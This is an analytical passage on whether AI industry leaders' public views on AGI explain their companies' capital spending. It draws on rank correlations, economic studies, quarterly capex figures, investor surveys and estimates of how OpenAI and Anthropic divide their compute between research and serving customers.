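A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and around 0 if they are unrelated. If *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks and *n* is the number of companies, it equals

1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Ranked from most to least publicly committed, the leaders of the five hyperscalers are roughly Zuckerberg, Pichai, Nadella, and then Jassy and Ellison, whose order is hard to decide. On the implied jump in spending from 2022, Meta ranks three places lower than its leader's stance would predict. If Ellison is ranked last, Oracle is four places higher than predicted and the other three companies are each one place off. The squared differences then add up to 28, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − (6 × 28)/120 = −0.4. The next table gives the correlation for each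 measure of spending and for both orderings of Jassy and Ellison.

| Measure of spending | Ellison ranked last | Jassy ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 capex in dollars | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 2025 capex relative to revenue | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Implied productivity jump from 2022 | −0.4 | 0 |

These results look like noise. A single doubtful judgement about two leaders moves the correlation by 0.4 and can change its sign.

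A low correlation across five companies does not prove that leaders' stance is irrelevant, because a sample this small could easily miss even a strong effect of belief on spending. Of the 120 possible orders of five companies, only five have a rank correlation of at least 0.9 with a given order, so the chance of reaching 0.9 by luck is 4.2%. For 0.8, it is 8 in 120, or 6.7%. A one-sided test at the usual 5% level therefore requires a correlation of at least 0.9, which allows at most one pair of neighbours to trade places. If a single company is two places out of order, the correlation falls to 0.7 and the result is not significant.

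Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied a related question with a much larger sample in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, which covers 510 large American companies from 2016 to 2025. They extracted the passages about AI from each company's annual filings and had a language model score them from 1 (no sign of adoption) to 5 (AI at the core of the business). They chose these filings because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements in them, which should limit hype.

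The score was not significantly related to capex. Most companies use AI through cloud services, so they can adopt it without building anything. The largest budgets belong to fewer than six companies and cover only about two years. Capex was about 4% of revenue in the median company-year, compared with 18–37% for the five hyperscalers in 2025.

The study measures how companies use AI, not what their leaders say about AGI. Researchers could apply the same approach to statements about AGI, but including more companies would not necessarily solve the problem. Leaders of banks and retailers may have views on AGI, but few of them would build a data centre whatever their views. The comparison needs companies that could plausibly spend tens of billions on compute, and there are few of those.

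### Apple, IBM and Safe Superintelligence

Apple could plausibly spend that much but hasn't. Yu and colleagues gave every "Magnificent Seven" technology company except Apple the top score for AI since 2023. They describe Apple as cautious about investing in AI and say it hasn't raised its capex the way its peers have.

Apple's restraint shows that competition doesn't force every rich technology company to invest heavily in AI. But it is weaker evidence of what Apple's leaders believe about AGI, because Apple can buy AI from others. TBPN Digest puts Apple's licence for Google's Gemini models at $1 billion a year, about a ninetieth of Alphabet's 2025 capex. A leader who expected AGI soon could still choose the licence if they thought that several companies would sell AGI and that customers would use it through a phone. Cook's public remarks don't show whether he thinks so.

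IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, is the clearest sceptic, and he has publicly explained his reasons for not building AI data centres. In late 2025, he estimated that filling a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $80 billion. At that price, the industry's ambitions of around 100 gigawatts would cost $8 trillion, and companies would need about $800 billion of profit a year just to pay the interest, which he saw no way to earn. He separately put the chance of current technology leading to AGI at between zero and 1%.

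Krishna's conclusion depends on his cost estimate as well as his view of AGI. He assumes $80 billion per gigawatt, which is twice the highest estimate that Wachter and Wachter cite and more than six times the $12.5 billion they use. At their figure, the same 100 gigawatts would cost $1.25 trillion and the interest would be $125 billion, which revenue from ordinary business customers might well cover. Krishna could therefore decide to build if he accepted a lower cost estimate, even if his view of AGI stayed the same.

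Oracle is a useful comparison for IBM because both are old companies that sell software and cloud services to businesses. IBM had more revenue in 2025, about $67 billion to Oracle's $57 billion, but Oracle's capex was more than ten times IBM's. If Ellison is a sceptic too, belief in AGI cannot explain this difference. Oracle is one of the main owners of the chips that OpenAI uses, so orders from AI developers can account for its higher spending.

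Safe Superintelligence is strongly committed to building superintelligence but has little money. It was founded in 2024 with a safe superintelligence as its only planned product. By November 2025 it had raised $3 billion, about as much as Amazon spent on capital expenditure every three and a half days in the third quarter of 2026.

Limited funding partly explains Sutskever's lower spending, but he also disagrees with the large laboratories about what AGI requires. He has argued that progress now depends more on new ideas than on additional compute. He also says the gap in research compute is smaller than the gap in total compute, because the big companies use much of theirs to serve customers. Expecting AGI leads to a large budget only if a leader also thinks compute will produce it.

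### Cloud businesses, cash and founders

Other differences between the companies might explain their spending better than stance does. One way to compare the explanations is to rank the seven established companies by their 2025 capex relative to revenue. From highest to lowest, they are Oracle, Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and IBM. Under each explanation, certain companies should rank near the top. The chance of a fit at least as good by luck is the share of all possible groups of the same size whose ranks add up to the same total or less.

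| Explanation | Companies it picks out | Chance of fitting at least this well by luck |
|---|---|---|
| The leader is committed or leans that way | Meta, Alphabet | 6 in 21, or 29% |
| The company has a large cloud business | Oracle, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon | 7 in 35, or 20% |
| Founders have most of the votes or a very large stake | Oracle, Meta, Alphabet | 2 in 35, or 6% |

A large cloud business gives a company a reason to build data centers even if its leaders don't believe in AGI. Four of the heavy spenders have one, and Apple and IBM do not. Meta also lacks one, but it was the second-heaviest spender in 2025. Although it could use spare capacity for advertising and its apps, it had fewer outside customers to share the risk. This makes Meta's spending the best single piece of evidence among the five hyperscalers that belief in AGI affects investment.

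Of the three explanations, founder control best fits the companies' spending. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, Larry Page and Sergey Brin control most of Alphabet's, and Ellison owns around two fifths of Oracle. Shareholders at these companies can do little about spending they dislike, whereas Jassy, Nadella, Cook and Krishna could lose their jobs over it. But the evidence is limited, because Microsoft and Alphabet are so close that a small accounting difference could reorder them, and because testing three explanations on only seven companies makes it more likely that one fits by chance.

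Founder control is also hard to separate from a leader's stance on AGI. A founder who cannot be dismissed is freer to spend heavily and to make bold forecasts, so heavy spending and bold forecasts could occur together even if neither caused the other. Alphabet helps a little in separating control from stance, because its founders hold the votes but its stance is coded from the words of a chief executive who is not one of them.

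A company's cash is a better guide to how long it can keep spending than to whether it spends. Apple has plenty of cash but builds little, while Oracle has built the most relative to its size and has had to borrow to do it. In the year to September 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) of $62 billion, down 70% from a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. In the third quarter, all of them except Microsoft had negative free cash flow. All four still expect to spend more in 2027. Money is a much tighter limit for developers such as Safe Superintelligence, which depend on investors.

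### When spending shapes the words

Stance and spending could also be correlated because of the circularity described earlier, in which a forecast of AGI makes contracts that a company has already signed look prudent to lenders and shareholders. Nadella has made this point about AI developers. Asked about their revenue forecasts, he replied that laboratories trying to raise money "have to put some numbers out there", according to the forum post on his view of AGI. He added that he felt great about what OpenAI and Anthropic had done so far.

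Companies that are behind in AI, or that sell something else, can benefit when their leaders express caution about it. IBM has no giant data centres to fill, so its leader loses nothing by calling them a bad investment.

When Microsoft's Nadella mocked self-declared AGI milestones in February 2025, he had a commercial reason to want the bar for AGI set high. Until Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their contract in October 2025, it limited Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Windows Central reported that the partnership defined AGI as a system capable of generating up to $100 billion in profit.

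His later remarks also suited Microsoft. In September 2026 he wrote that superintelligence "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" and presented Microsoft's offer of broad access and choice as the alternative (Raj, 2026, *AI must help humanity or it's not worth pursuing*). When he called himself AGI-pilled in November, he was answering questions about Anthropic's new office products, which compete with Microsoft's. Infobae's *Satya Nadella advirtió que un solo modelo de IA podría dominar la* (2026) notes that his proposed remedy, many models instead of one, matched the products Microsoft had just announced. La Notizia's *Microsoft, Nadella* makes the same criticism but adds that a risk can be real even if the person warning about it would profit.

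Commercial interest can explain why Nadella dismissed AGI in 2025 and why he took it seriously in 2026, and it could probably have explained the reverse. Because it can explain almost any statement, it is not evidence that a particular one was insincere.

The order of events is more informative. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no data centres to justify then, so spending can't have produced that view, although it may have influenced his later, more confident forecasts. The order is less clear at Meta. Its capital spending was already rising in 2024, a year before Zuckerberg created a laboratory to build superintelligence and wrote that the goal was in sight, and it has risen much faster since.

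Statements that work against a company's interests are harder to dismiss as salesmanship. Altman and Musk both backed Amodei's September 2026 call to improve AI models more slowly. According to Raj, OpenAI also postponed its share offering until 2027, and Altman said the year's focus was on safety. A company that has to fill data centres gains little by telling investors that progress should slow down, unless it expects the slowdown to hold back its rivals too.

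## Whether spending changes when expectations change

Comparing companies makes it hard to separate the effect of their leaders' views from the effects of other differences, such as having a cloud business or a controlling founder. Following one company over time keeps most of those differences constant. If belief drives spending, a company's budget should grow after its leader becomes more confident about AGI and shrink after its leader starts to doubt it. Data centres take a long time to build, so the change should appear first in plans and leases, and perhaps a year later in capex.

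### What finance chiefs expect and what their companies spend

Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer (2016), in *Expectations and Investment*, tested this link at ordinary companies. Every quarter, a Duke University survey asks the finance chiefs of American companies how much they expect earnings and capital spending to change over the next 12 months. The three economists compared the answers with what the companies then spent. They had averages across all companies for 1998–2012 and 1,133 observations from individual companies for 2005–2012. In simplified form, they estimated

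growth in investment = a + b · (expected growth in earnings) + other factors

They found that *b* was about 0.6. A company whose finance chief expects earnings to grow by 20% rather than 10% therefore tends to have investment growth about six percentage points higher. The link weakened but did not disappear when the economists accounted for share prices, borrowing costs, recent cash flow and economic uncertainty. When they included several of these factors at once, *b* fell to 0.36 for individual companies and 0.22 for the average.

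Expectations therefore predict spending, but inferring expectations from spending is much harder, especially for a single company. The first two rows of the table come from the study's simplest regressions. The third follows from them, because the slope for predicting expectations from spending equals the share of variation explained divided by *b*.

| | All companies together | Individual companies |
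|---|---|---|
| Extra investment growth for 10 points more expected earnings growth | 7.0 points | 6.0 points |
| Share of the variation in investment growth explained | 38% | 4% |
| Extra expected earnings growth to infer from 10 points more investment growth | 5.4 points | 0.7 points |

If one company's investment growth rises by 10 points, an observer should raise their estimate of what its finance chief expects by less than one point. If investment growth for companies as a whole rises by 10 points, the observer should raise their estimate of what finance chiefs as a group expect by more than five points. Individual budgets change for many reasons, and most of these changes cancel out in the average. This supports the idea that total AI spending is better evidence of what the industry expects than any one company's budget is of what its leader expects. But the four largest AI spenders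 raised their capex by 84% in a year, far outside the range for most of these companies, so the exact slopes shouldn't be applied to them.

Investment might also shape expectations, as it may for AI leaders who have data centres to fill. Gennaioli and colleagues checked this with another survey question, in which finance chiefs rated their optimism about the American economy from 0 to 100. The rating was also correlated with investment, and one company's building plans are unlikely to make its finance chief more optimistic about the whole economy.

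These findings apply only partly to AGI. The finance chiefs answered a survey about earnings, whereas AI leaders speak publicly about a technology and have an audience to persuade. Someone can also expect high earnings from AI without expecting AGI. The study left out companies that had lost money over the past year, which would exclude most AI developers. The survey covered only the next 12 months, although stock analysts' forecasts suggest that expectations for one year carry over strongly to the next two.

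*Long Term Expectations and Aggregate Fluctuations*, by Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, reports that investment boomed when analysts were optimistic about the long-term earnings of large American companies. Earnings growth then disappointed, and the economy contracted one to two years later. Finance chiefs make a similar mistake over shorter periods. When companies' earnings rose by one percentage point relative to their assets, earnings growth over the next year slowed by about 12 points on average, but finance chiefs expected it to slow by only three. If AI leaders also extrapolate from good years, the revenue growth of 2026 could have led them to build too much because of a sincere but mistaken expectation.

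### Confidence and cash

In 2005, Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate published a study of overconfident chief executives at large American companies, using data from 1980 to 1994. Chief executives already depend on their company for salary and reputation, so they should usually cash in their stock options once the options are worth a lot. Malmendier and Tate classed executives who repeatedly held on to such options as overconfident.

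These executives' investment rose and fell more with their company's cash flow than other executives' did, particularly at companies that relied on selling shares to raise money. An overconfident executive overrates the company's projects and so thinks its shares are priced too low to sell. Such an executive invests too much when the company has plenty of cash, but may turn down good projects when funding them would mean issuing shares.

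For AI companies, this means a leader's confidence may affect the budget only once there is money to spend. SpaceX could be an example. Musk had been making bold predictions about the early arrival of superhuman AI for years before the company sold shares to the public in June 2026. After the sale, SpaceX planned to invest $88.1 billion that year and spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua, a Ukrainian news site summarising the Financial Times. The money from the sale was new, but so was Anthropic's large contract with SpaceXAI. The case also fits the theory imperfectly, because Musk was willing to sell shares.

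Malmendier and Tate infer executives' confidence from their personal holdings in their companies, which would be a better measure for AI leaders than their speeches. A founder who expects AGI soon and thinks the company will profit from it has a reason to keep nearly all their shares. But these holdings would reflect confidence in the company as a whole, which could come from its cloud computing or advertising business as easily as from AGI.

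### Microsoft gives up leases and then wants more

Microsoft is the clearest case of a hyperscaler changing its mind. In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases with at least two data-centre operators. A month later, they estimated that it had abandoned about two gigawatts of projects in the United States and Europe over the previous six months. In April, Microsoft confirmed that it was slowing or pausing some early-stage projects, including a $1 billion development in Ohio.

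The next table shows quarterly capex from the results of Microsoft and Meta. Microsoft's figures include finance leases.

| Quarter | Microsoft | Meta | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2024 | $22.6 billion | $14.8 billion | Microsoft is giving up leases |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | $21.4 billion | $13.7 billion | Nadella mocks self-declared AGI milestones |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | $24.2 billion | $17.0 billion | Meta sets up its superintelligence laboratory |
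| Jul–Sep 2025 | $34.9 billion | $19.4 billion | Zuckerberg writes that superintelligence is in sight |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | $37.5 billion | $22.1 billion | Microsoft plans to double its data-centre footprint in two years |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | $45.2 billion | $34.9 billion | Microsoft's suppliers deliver late |

The retreat barely shows in Microsoft's capex because the abandoned leases were for buildings that would have opened later. Capex dipped by 5% for one quarter, but the company spent $88 billion in the year to June 2025, more than the $80 billion it had said it would spend.

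In February 2025, Nadella was dismissive of AGI and expected the industry to overbuild, which is consistent with Microsoft's retreat. But when an interviewer asked him in November about the pause, he gave business reasons. He didn't want Microsoft to become a host for one giant customer, which at the time meant OpenAI, or to fill its sites with a single generation of chips, because later generations need different power and cooling. Microsoft had given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing in January 2025, and TD Cowen's analysts linked the cancelled projects to Microsoft's decision not to support more of OpenAI's training.

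A leader who expects AGI within three years could accept those reasons too, but would probably find them less persuasive, because capacity that is ready when AGI arrives would be extremely valuable even if the chips were a generation old. The retreat is some evidence that Nadella wasn't planning for AGI soon. It is little evidence about the rest of the industry, since Google and Meta took over some of the capacity that Microsoft gave up, according to TD Cowen.

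Microsoft then reversed course within a few months. Its capex jumped by 44% between the second and third quarters of 2025, and the data-centre leases it had signed but not yet begun more than doubled between June 2025 and March 2026. Nadella didn't call himself "AGI-pilled" until November 2026, over a year after the jump in capex. His new view could have caused the jump only if he had adopted it long before he said so.

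Customer demand fits the timing much better. Revenue growth at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose from 31% at the end of 2024 to 39% in the second quarter of 2025, and the company announced its plan to double its footprint that October. Nadella had looked forward to renting other companies' surplus capacity cheaply in 2027 and 2028. Instead, Microsoft was short of capacity in 2025 and signed large contracts with neoclouds. Nadella's expectations about customer demand, rather than about AGI, seem to have changed Microsoft's spending.

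### Zuckerberg's turn to superintelligence

Zuckerberg changed his public stance in the opposite direction within 18 months. In January 2024 he named general intelligence as Meta's long-term goal, and by July 2025 he was writing about superintelligence in a public letter.

Meta had planned most of the increase in its 2025 capex before Zuckerberg's letter. It spent $39 billion in 2024. In January 2025 it forecast $60–65 billion for the year, and in April it raised the forecast to $64–72 billion. On the day of the letter, it raised only the bottom of the range, to $66 billion. It ended up spending $72 billion.

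Some of Meta's other spending did change at the same time as its language. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive to lead its new superintelligence laboratory. It also offered very large pay packages to researchers from rival companies. A company can hire people and buy shares within weeks, so this spending is better evidence of a sudden change in priorities than capex is. But Meta may also have spent the money because it needed to catch up after its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April.

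Meta's first annual capex plan that could fully reflect the shift came in January 2026, about six months after the letter. According to Fitzgerald, Meta forecast $115–135 billion for the year. By October it had raised the forecast to $135–145 billion, a range whose midpoint is 94% higher than the 2025 total.

Comparing Meta with companies whose leaders did not make a similar shift gives an estimate of how much the new stance added to its spending. Amazon and Alphabet together spent $223 billion in 2025 and plan to spend about $420 billion in 2026, an increase of 88%. Meta's increase is only six percentage points larger, or about $4 billion on a budget of $72 billion. That gap could easily be chance, because the planned increases at Amazon (67%) and Alphabet (120%) differ by much more.

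Without Zuckerberg's ambitions, Meta's budget might have grown more slowly than the other companies' budgets, because Meta lacks a large cloud business. This comparison would miss that effect. But Meta's advertising revenue was also growing fast, which gave it more money and more uses for AI. The timing shows only that Zuckerberg's new stance was compatible with the larger budget of 2026. His new stance can't explain the increase that came before it.

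### Longer timelines and larger budgets

The investor dcahn claimed that budgets and researchers' expectations were diverging in 2025. That depends on what those researchers said and whether it mattered to the people who set the budgets. If leaders had been buying chips mainly because they thought AGI was close, longer timelines should have made them buy fewer.

His examples are weaker than they first appear. He cites Ilya Sutskever, who said in December 2024 that the established way of training models on ever more internet text was ending. Sutskever was talking about methods and did not give a later date for AGI. He also cites Sam Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, in which Altman predicted that the change would feel gradual but also wrote that the take-off had already started. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since left, is a better example. He expected a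 "decade of agents" and told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about ten years away.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, also moved his forecast later. In November 2025 he said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now tended to say "around 2030". A delay this long should matter to someone who buys chips only for AGI. A chip put into use in early 2027 that lasts six years would have about five years of use after AGI if AGI arrived at the end of 2027. If AGI arrived at the end of 2030, the chip would have only about two, and the buyer would do better to wait for newer chips.

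The budgets rose instead. As of January, by Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend at least $640 billion in 2026. As of July, they planned to spend $720–745 billion. Neither Karpathy nor Kokotajlo approves any of these budgets, so their forecasts would be relevant only if the leaders who do had changed their views in the same direction. Those leaders' public statements don't show that. Amodei kept to his early dates, Zuckerberg became more confident, and Jassy gave no date that he could have moved.

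The episode shows that pessimism among prominent researchers isn't enough to slow spending when customers are asking for more capacity. It doesn't show that leaders ignore their own timelines. A stronger test would track a company's spending plans for several quarters after a leader who controls a large budget announces a later date for AGI. The nearest case is Nadella in early 2025, and he changed course once demand picked up.

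### Spending that investors did not want

Another explanation is that companies spend heavily on AI to please investors. A chief executive who doubts AGI might still announce a large budget if shareholders favor ambitious plans over cautious ones. If this explanation is right, spending should slow when investors turn against it, and many investors had turned against it by the autumn of 2026.

Fitzgerald estimates that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent just over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier and 22% more than in the previous quarter. The Financial Times, cited by Finance.ua, puts the total at $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Nearly all of the difference between the two totals comes from Amazon, for which Fitzgerald includes finance leases. The table combines Fitzgerald's capex figures with free cash flow from the Financial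 Times and share price reactions from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

| Company | Capex | Change on the year | Free cash flow | Share price after results | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | −$33.5 billion | About −7% | Revenue and earnings below forecasts |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | +114% | −$9.1 billion | Almost −13% | Search grew 12%, against 15% expected |
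| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | About +30% | +$18.6 billion | About +4% | Azure revenue grew 48% |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | −$2.1 billion | – | First negative free cash flow since its 2012 listing |

A year earlier, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined free cash flow of $36.4 billion for the quarter. The figures in the table add up to −$44.7 billion, a drop of about $81 billion. Their capex rose by about $85 billion over the same period, which accounts for almost all of the drop, though Alphabet also had to pay a European fine and build up stocks of chips for sale. Since cash from operations had hardly grown, Malmendier and Tate's finding about cash flow can't explain a capex increase of this size.

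After the results, the four companies' combined market value fell by almost $900 billion, according to Finance.ua. Alphabet alone lost about $500 billion. Capex can't explain the whole fall, however. Alphabet's capex was below the $55.1 billion analysts had expected, but its search business was slowing, and its managers acknowledged that AI answers did not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links. Amazon's holiday sales forecast was weak. Microsoft, whose shares rose, had increased its capex the least, but it had also beaten forecasts for revenue and earnings, so investors may simply have been rewarding growth.

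Bank of America asks fund managers about investment more directly in its monthly survey. In November 2026, only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020, according to Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה*. Fifty-two percent expected at least one AI hyperscaler to announce a cut within six months, up from 30% in October. CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* quotes the bank's analysts as saying that investors' "big message" was to pause or slow AI capital spending.

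The survey covered only 169 managers with $461 billion between them, which is less than Alphabet lost in value after its results. Managers can also expect a cut without wanting one. A record net 38% said that companies were investing too much, which is the share who said so minus the share who said the opposite. The managers still held more technology shares than their benchmarks would suggest, although the margin had shrunk sharply since October.

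The companies published their results in October, so they could not have been responding to the November survey. A fairer test starts a year earlier, when Bank of America asked the same questions. In November 2025, 29% of fund managers wanted more capital spending, according to Asianet Newsable's *BofA Survey Finds Most Fund Managers Now Worried About Overinvestment*. For the first time in the survey's 20 years of data, the prevailing view was that companies were investing too much. The bank's analysts titled their note "Slow down, hyperscalers" and attributed the worry to the size and financing of the AI boom.

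The companies instead added about $90 billion to their 2026 plans between January and July. In October 2026, with free cash flow already negative, Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Alphabet said its capex would "increase significantly". Fitzgerald expects the four to spend about a trillion dollars in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slows down. Jassy told analysts that spreading the cost over 25 years might be more convenient, but that the opportunity required spending sooner. Shareholders could remove Jassy but not Zuckerberg, so Jassy's persistence is stronger evidence than Zuckerberg's that leaders don't spend to please shareholders.

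So leaders probably didn't set their 2026 budgets to win immediate approval from investors. They might still expect approval later. Microsoft's shares rose because its cloud business was growing, and a company that stops building in 2026 will have less capacity to sell in 2028. Investors who dislike the spending may dislike those lost sales too. A leader who spends against shareholders' wishes probably expects a large return, but because customers are waiting for capacity, that return could come from ordinary cloud services.

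If one of the hyperscalers announces a spending cut by the spring of 2027 because lenders want higher interest rates, the company may still expect as much from AI as before. A cut would be much clearer evidence of doubt if the company still had money and unserved customers.

### A shortfall that looked like doubt

Microsoft cut its capex forecast for the calendar year by about $5 billion, to $170 billion, after late deliveries left its third-quarter capex short by the same amount. Someone looking for signs of doubt could have read this as the first hyperscaler losing confidence.

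But Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. She expected part of the delayed capacity to arrive in the first half of 2027, according to udn's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, neoclouds that rent capacity to Microsoft, fell by about 5% after the announcement. Microsoft depends on such companies partly because it had too little capacity of its own in 2025, so its earlier caution about leases may have contributed to the shortfall. Hood also forecast more than $50 billion of capex for the next quarter, which a leader who doubted AI would have had less reason to do.

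The mix of Microsoft's capex may be better evidence of its expectations than the total. About 75% of its capex in the quarter went on short-lived equipment such as processors, up from 50% a year earlier. Spending on long-lived assets therefore fell from about $17 billion to $11 billion, even as total capex grew. Data centres still made up 35% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure.

A company that is sure of demand for the next few years but unsure about the 2030s would shift its budget from buildings to chips, because buildings last far longer. So would a company that had finished a round of construction and was now filling the buildings. Microsoft was also renting more space, and the timing of large leases can change the split from quarter to quarter. Several more quarters of falling investment in buildings, with no matching rise in leases, would favour the first explanation.

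## What the computing power is used for

How a company divides its computing power between running finished models for paying users and doing research could be better evidence of its leader's expectations about AGI than how much computing power it buys. Running finished models brings in revenue whether or not AGI arrives, while a very large research run with no planned product pays off mainly if AI capabilities keep rising.

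Suppose a company could use $1 billion of compute either to serve customers, bringing in $1.5 billion, or to run a research project that yields $5 billion with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. If it has enough chips for both, the project is worth its cost when *p* is above 20%. If it has to choose, the project's expected yield must also exceed $1.5 billion, which requires *p* to be above 30%. Research during a chip shortage is therefore stronger evidence that the company believes the project will succeed than research on spare chips.

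Research spending is limited evidence of what a leader expects from AGI, because most research also protects current sales. A developer that stopped training new models would soon lose customers to rivals, so even a leader who expects only modest improvements needs a research budget.

### How developers divide their compute

The table gives the main estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic. Research includes training.

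| Developer and period | Research | Serving | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion (74%) | $1.8 billion (26%) | Press reports of investor documents |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion (half) | About $8 billion (half) | Reported cloud spending |
| OpenAI, 2025, payments to Microsoft only | $10.6 billion (62%) | $6.0 billion (35%) | Audited accounts |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) | Press reports |
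| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion (66%) | At most $2.4 billion for customers (27%), plus free use | Share prospectus |

Epoch AI based its 2024 figures on documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so the last quarter was a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion. If it had assumed three, research and training would come to $6 billion, or 77% of the total, so the assumption has little effect on their share.

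Sources differ on how much of OpenAI's 2025 compute spending went to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the company's cloud spending at $16.3 billion, about half of it for research. But Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports from audited accounts that OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft alone were $17.2 billion, mostly for research and development. That figure may include more than compute, and it excludes payments to other suppliers such as Oracle and CoreWeave. Research probably took between half and two thirds of OpenAI's compute spending that year.

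The share of OpenAI's computing power used to serve its models rose between 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic's share fell from at most 44% in the first half of 2025 to at most 27% a year later, according to Tom's Hardware. Altman and Amodei both stayed committed to AGI throughout, so a change of belief is a poor explanation for either shift. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of free users to serve, and Anthropic was short of capacity. Demand can also change how a company uses its computing power within days. When a new image generator brought a rush of users to ChatGPT in March 2025, OpenAI borrowed capacity from its research division, according to UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*.

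The level of Anthropic's research spending is more informative than the trend. In the first half of 2026, the company had $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, so it brought in $6.80 for each dollar spent serving them. If customers would have bought more at the same prices, Anthropic gave up several dollars of sales for every dollar of computing power it used for research. The actual loss was smaller because prices would have fallen as supply grew. Even so, Anthropic's leaders must have expected a large return from research, though part of that return was having a competitive model to sell the following year.

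Only a minority of research compute spending goes to the final training run, which produces the released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. It finds 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that published their accounts when they went public. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of the computation is probably higher.

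The estimates for single runs are rough. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI assumed 40,000–100,000 H100 chips running for 90–165 days at $1.50–3 per chip-hour. Near the middle of those ranges, 63,000 chips for 122 days at $2.10 would cost about $390 million. Using the lowest value of all three gives $130 million, and using the highest gives $1.2 billion.

Outsiders can barely estimate the split at Google and Meta. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used 46% of Google's working AI chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 32–67%. Its estimate for Meta's superintelligence laboratory is 52%, with an interval of 33–81%, and it calls this figure rough. These intervals are too wide to show which company favours frontier research more. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capex would go to its core business, which includes recommending posts and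 advertisements. According to Epoch AI, frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a large part of total spending on chips is not directly connected with pursuing AGI.

In 2025, Alphabet reported $16.8 billion in shared costs, mostly for central AI research, which was about 4% of its revenue. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on all research and development, almost one and a half times its revenue. OpenAI's survival depended on its research succeeding, while Alphabet could afford a similar programme without putting the company at risk.

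### Why GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Until 2025, each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue the trend. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model. Someone looking for signs of doubt could interpret this as OpenAI giving up on larger training runs.

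A more likely explanation is how developers train models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, developers refine it with examples, human feedback and practice on problems with checkable answers. In 2024, OpenAI found that more practice on such problems greatly improved a model's reasoning. Post-training still used much less compute than pretraining at that point. Epoch AI assumed that it took between 1% and 30% as much for OpenAI's early reasoning models.

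If pretraining costs $100 million and post-training costs $10 million, tripling post-training raises the total from $110 million to $130 million, while tripling pretraining raises it to $310 million. A company that gets similar gains from tripling either one will expand post-training first, whatever its leader thinks about AGI.

GPT-4.5 performed about as well as expected for its pretraining compute, so it was not a technical failure. tmychow found this in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* by extrapolating from Meta's Llama 3 models, which came in many sizes. But GPT-4.5 was expensive to run. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for its input and 10 times as much for its output as for GPT-4o, according to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

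OpenAI could have applied the new post-training to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken more time and compute, and that competition made OpenAI unwilling to wait. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A smaller final training run alongside a much larger research budget looks like a change of method. A fall in both would have been better evidence of doubt.

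### The scaling bet of 2018 to 2022

Leaders' beliefs about AGI do seem to have distinguished companies in the years before ChatGPT, when OpenAI trained ever larger language models and richer laboratories scaled up more slowly. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017. The table lists prominent models and their number of parameters, the values that a model learns.

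| Model | Developer | Published | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 0.1 billion |
| BERT | Google | October 2018 | 0.3 billion |
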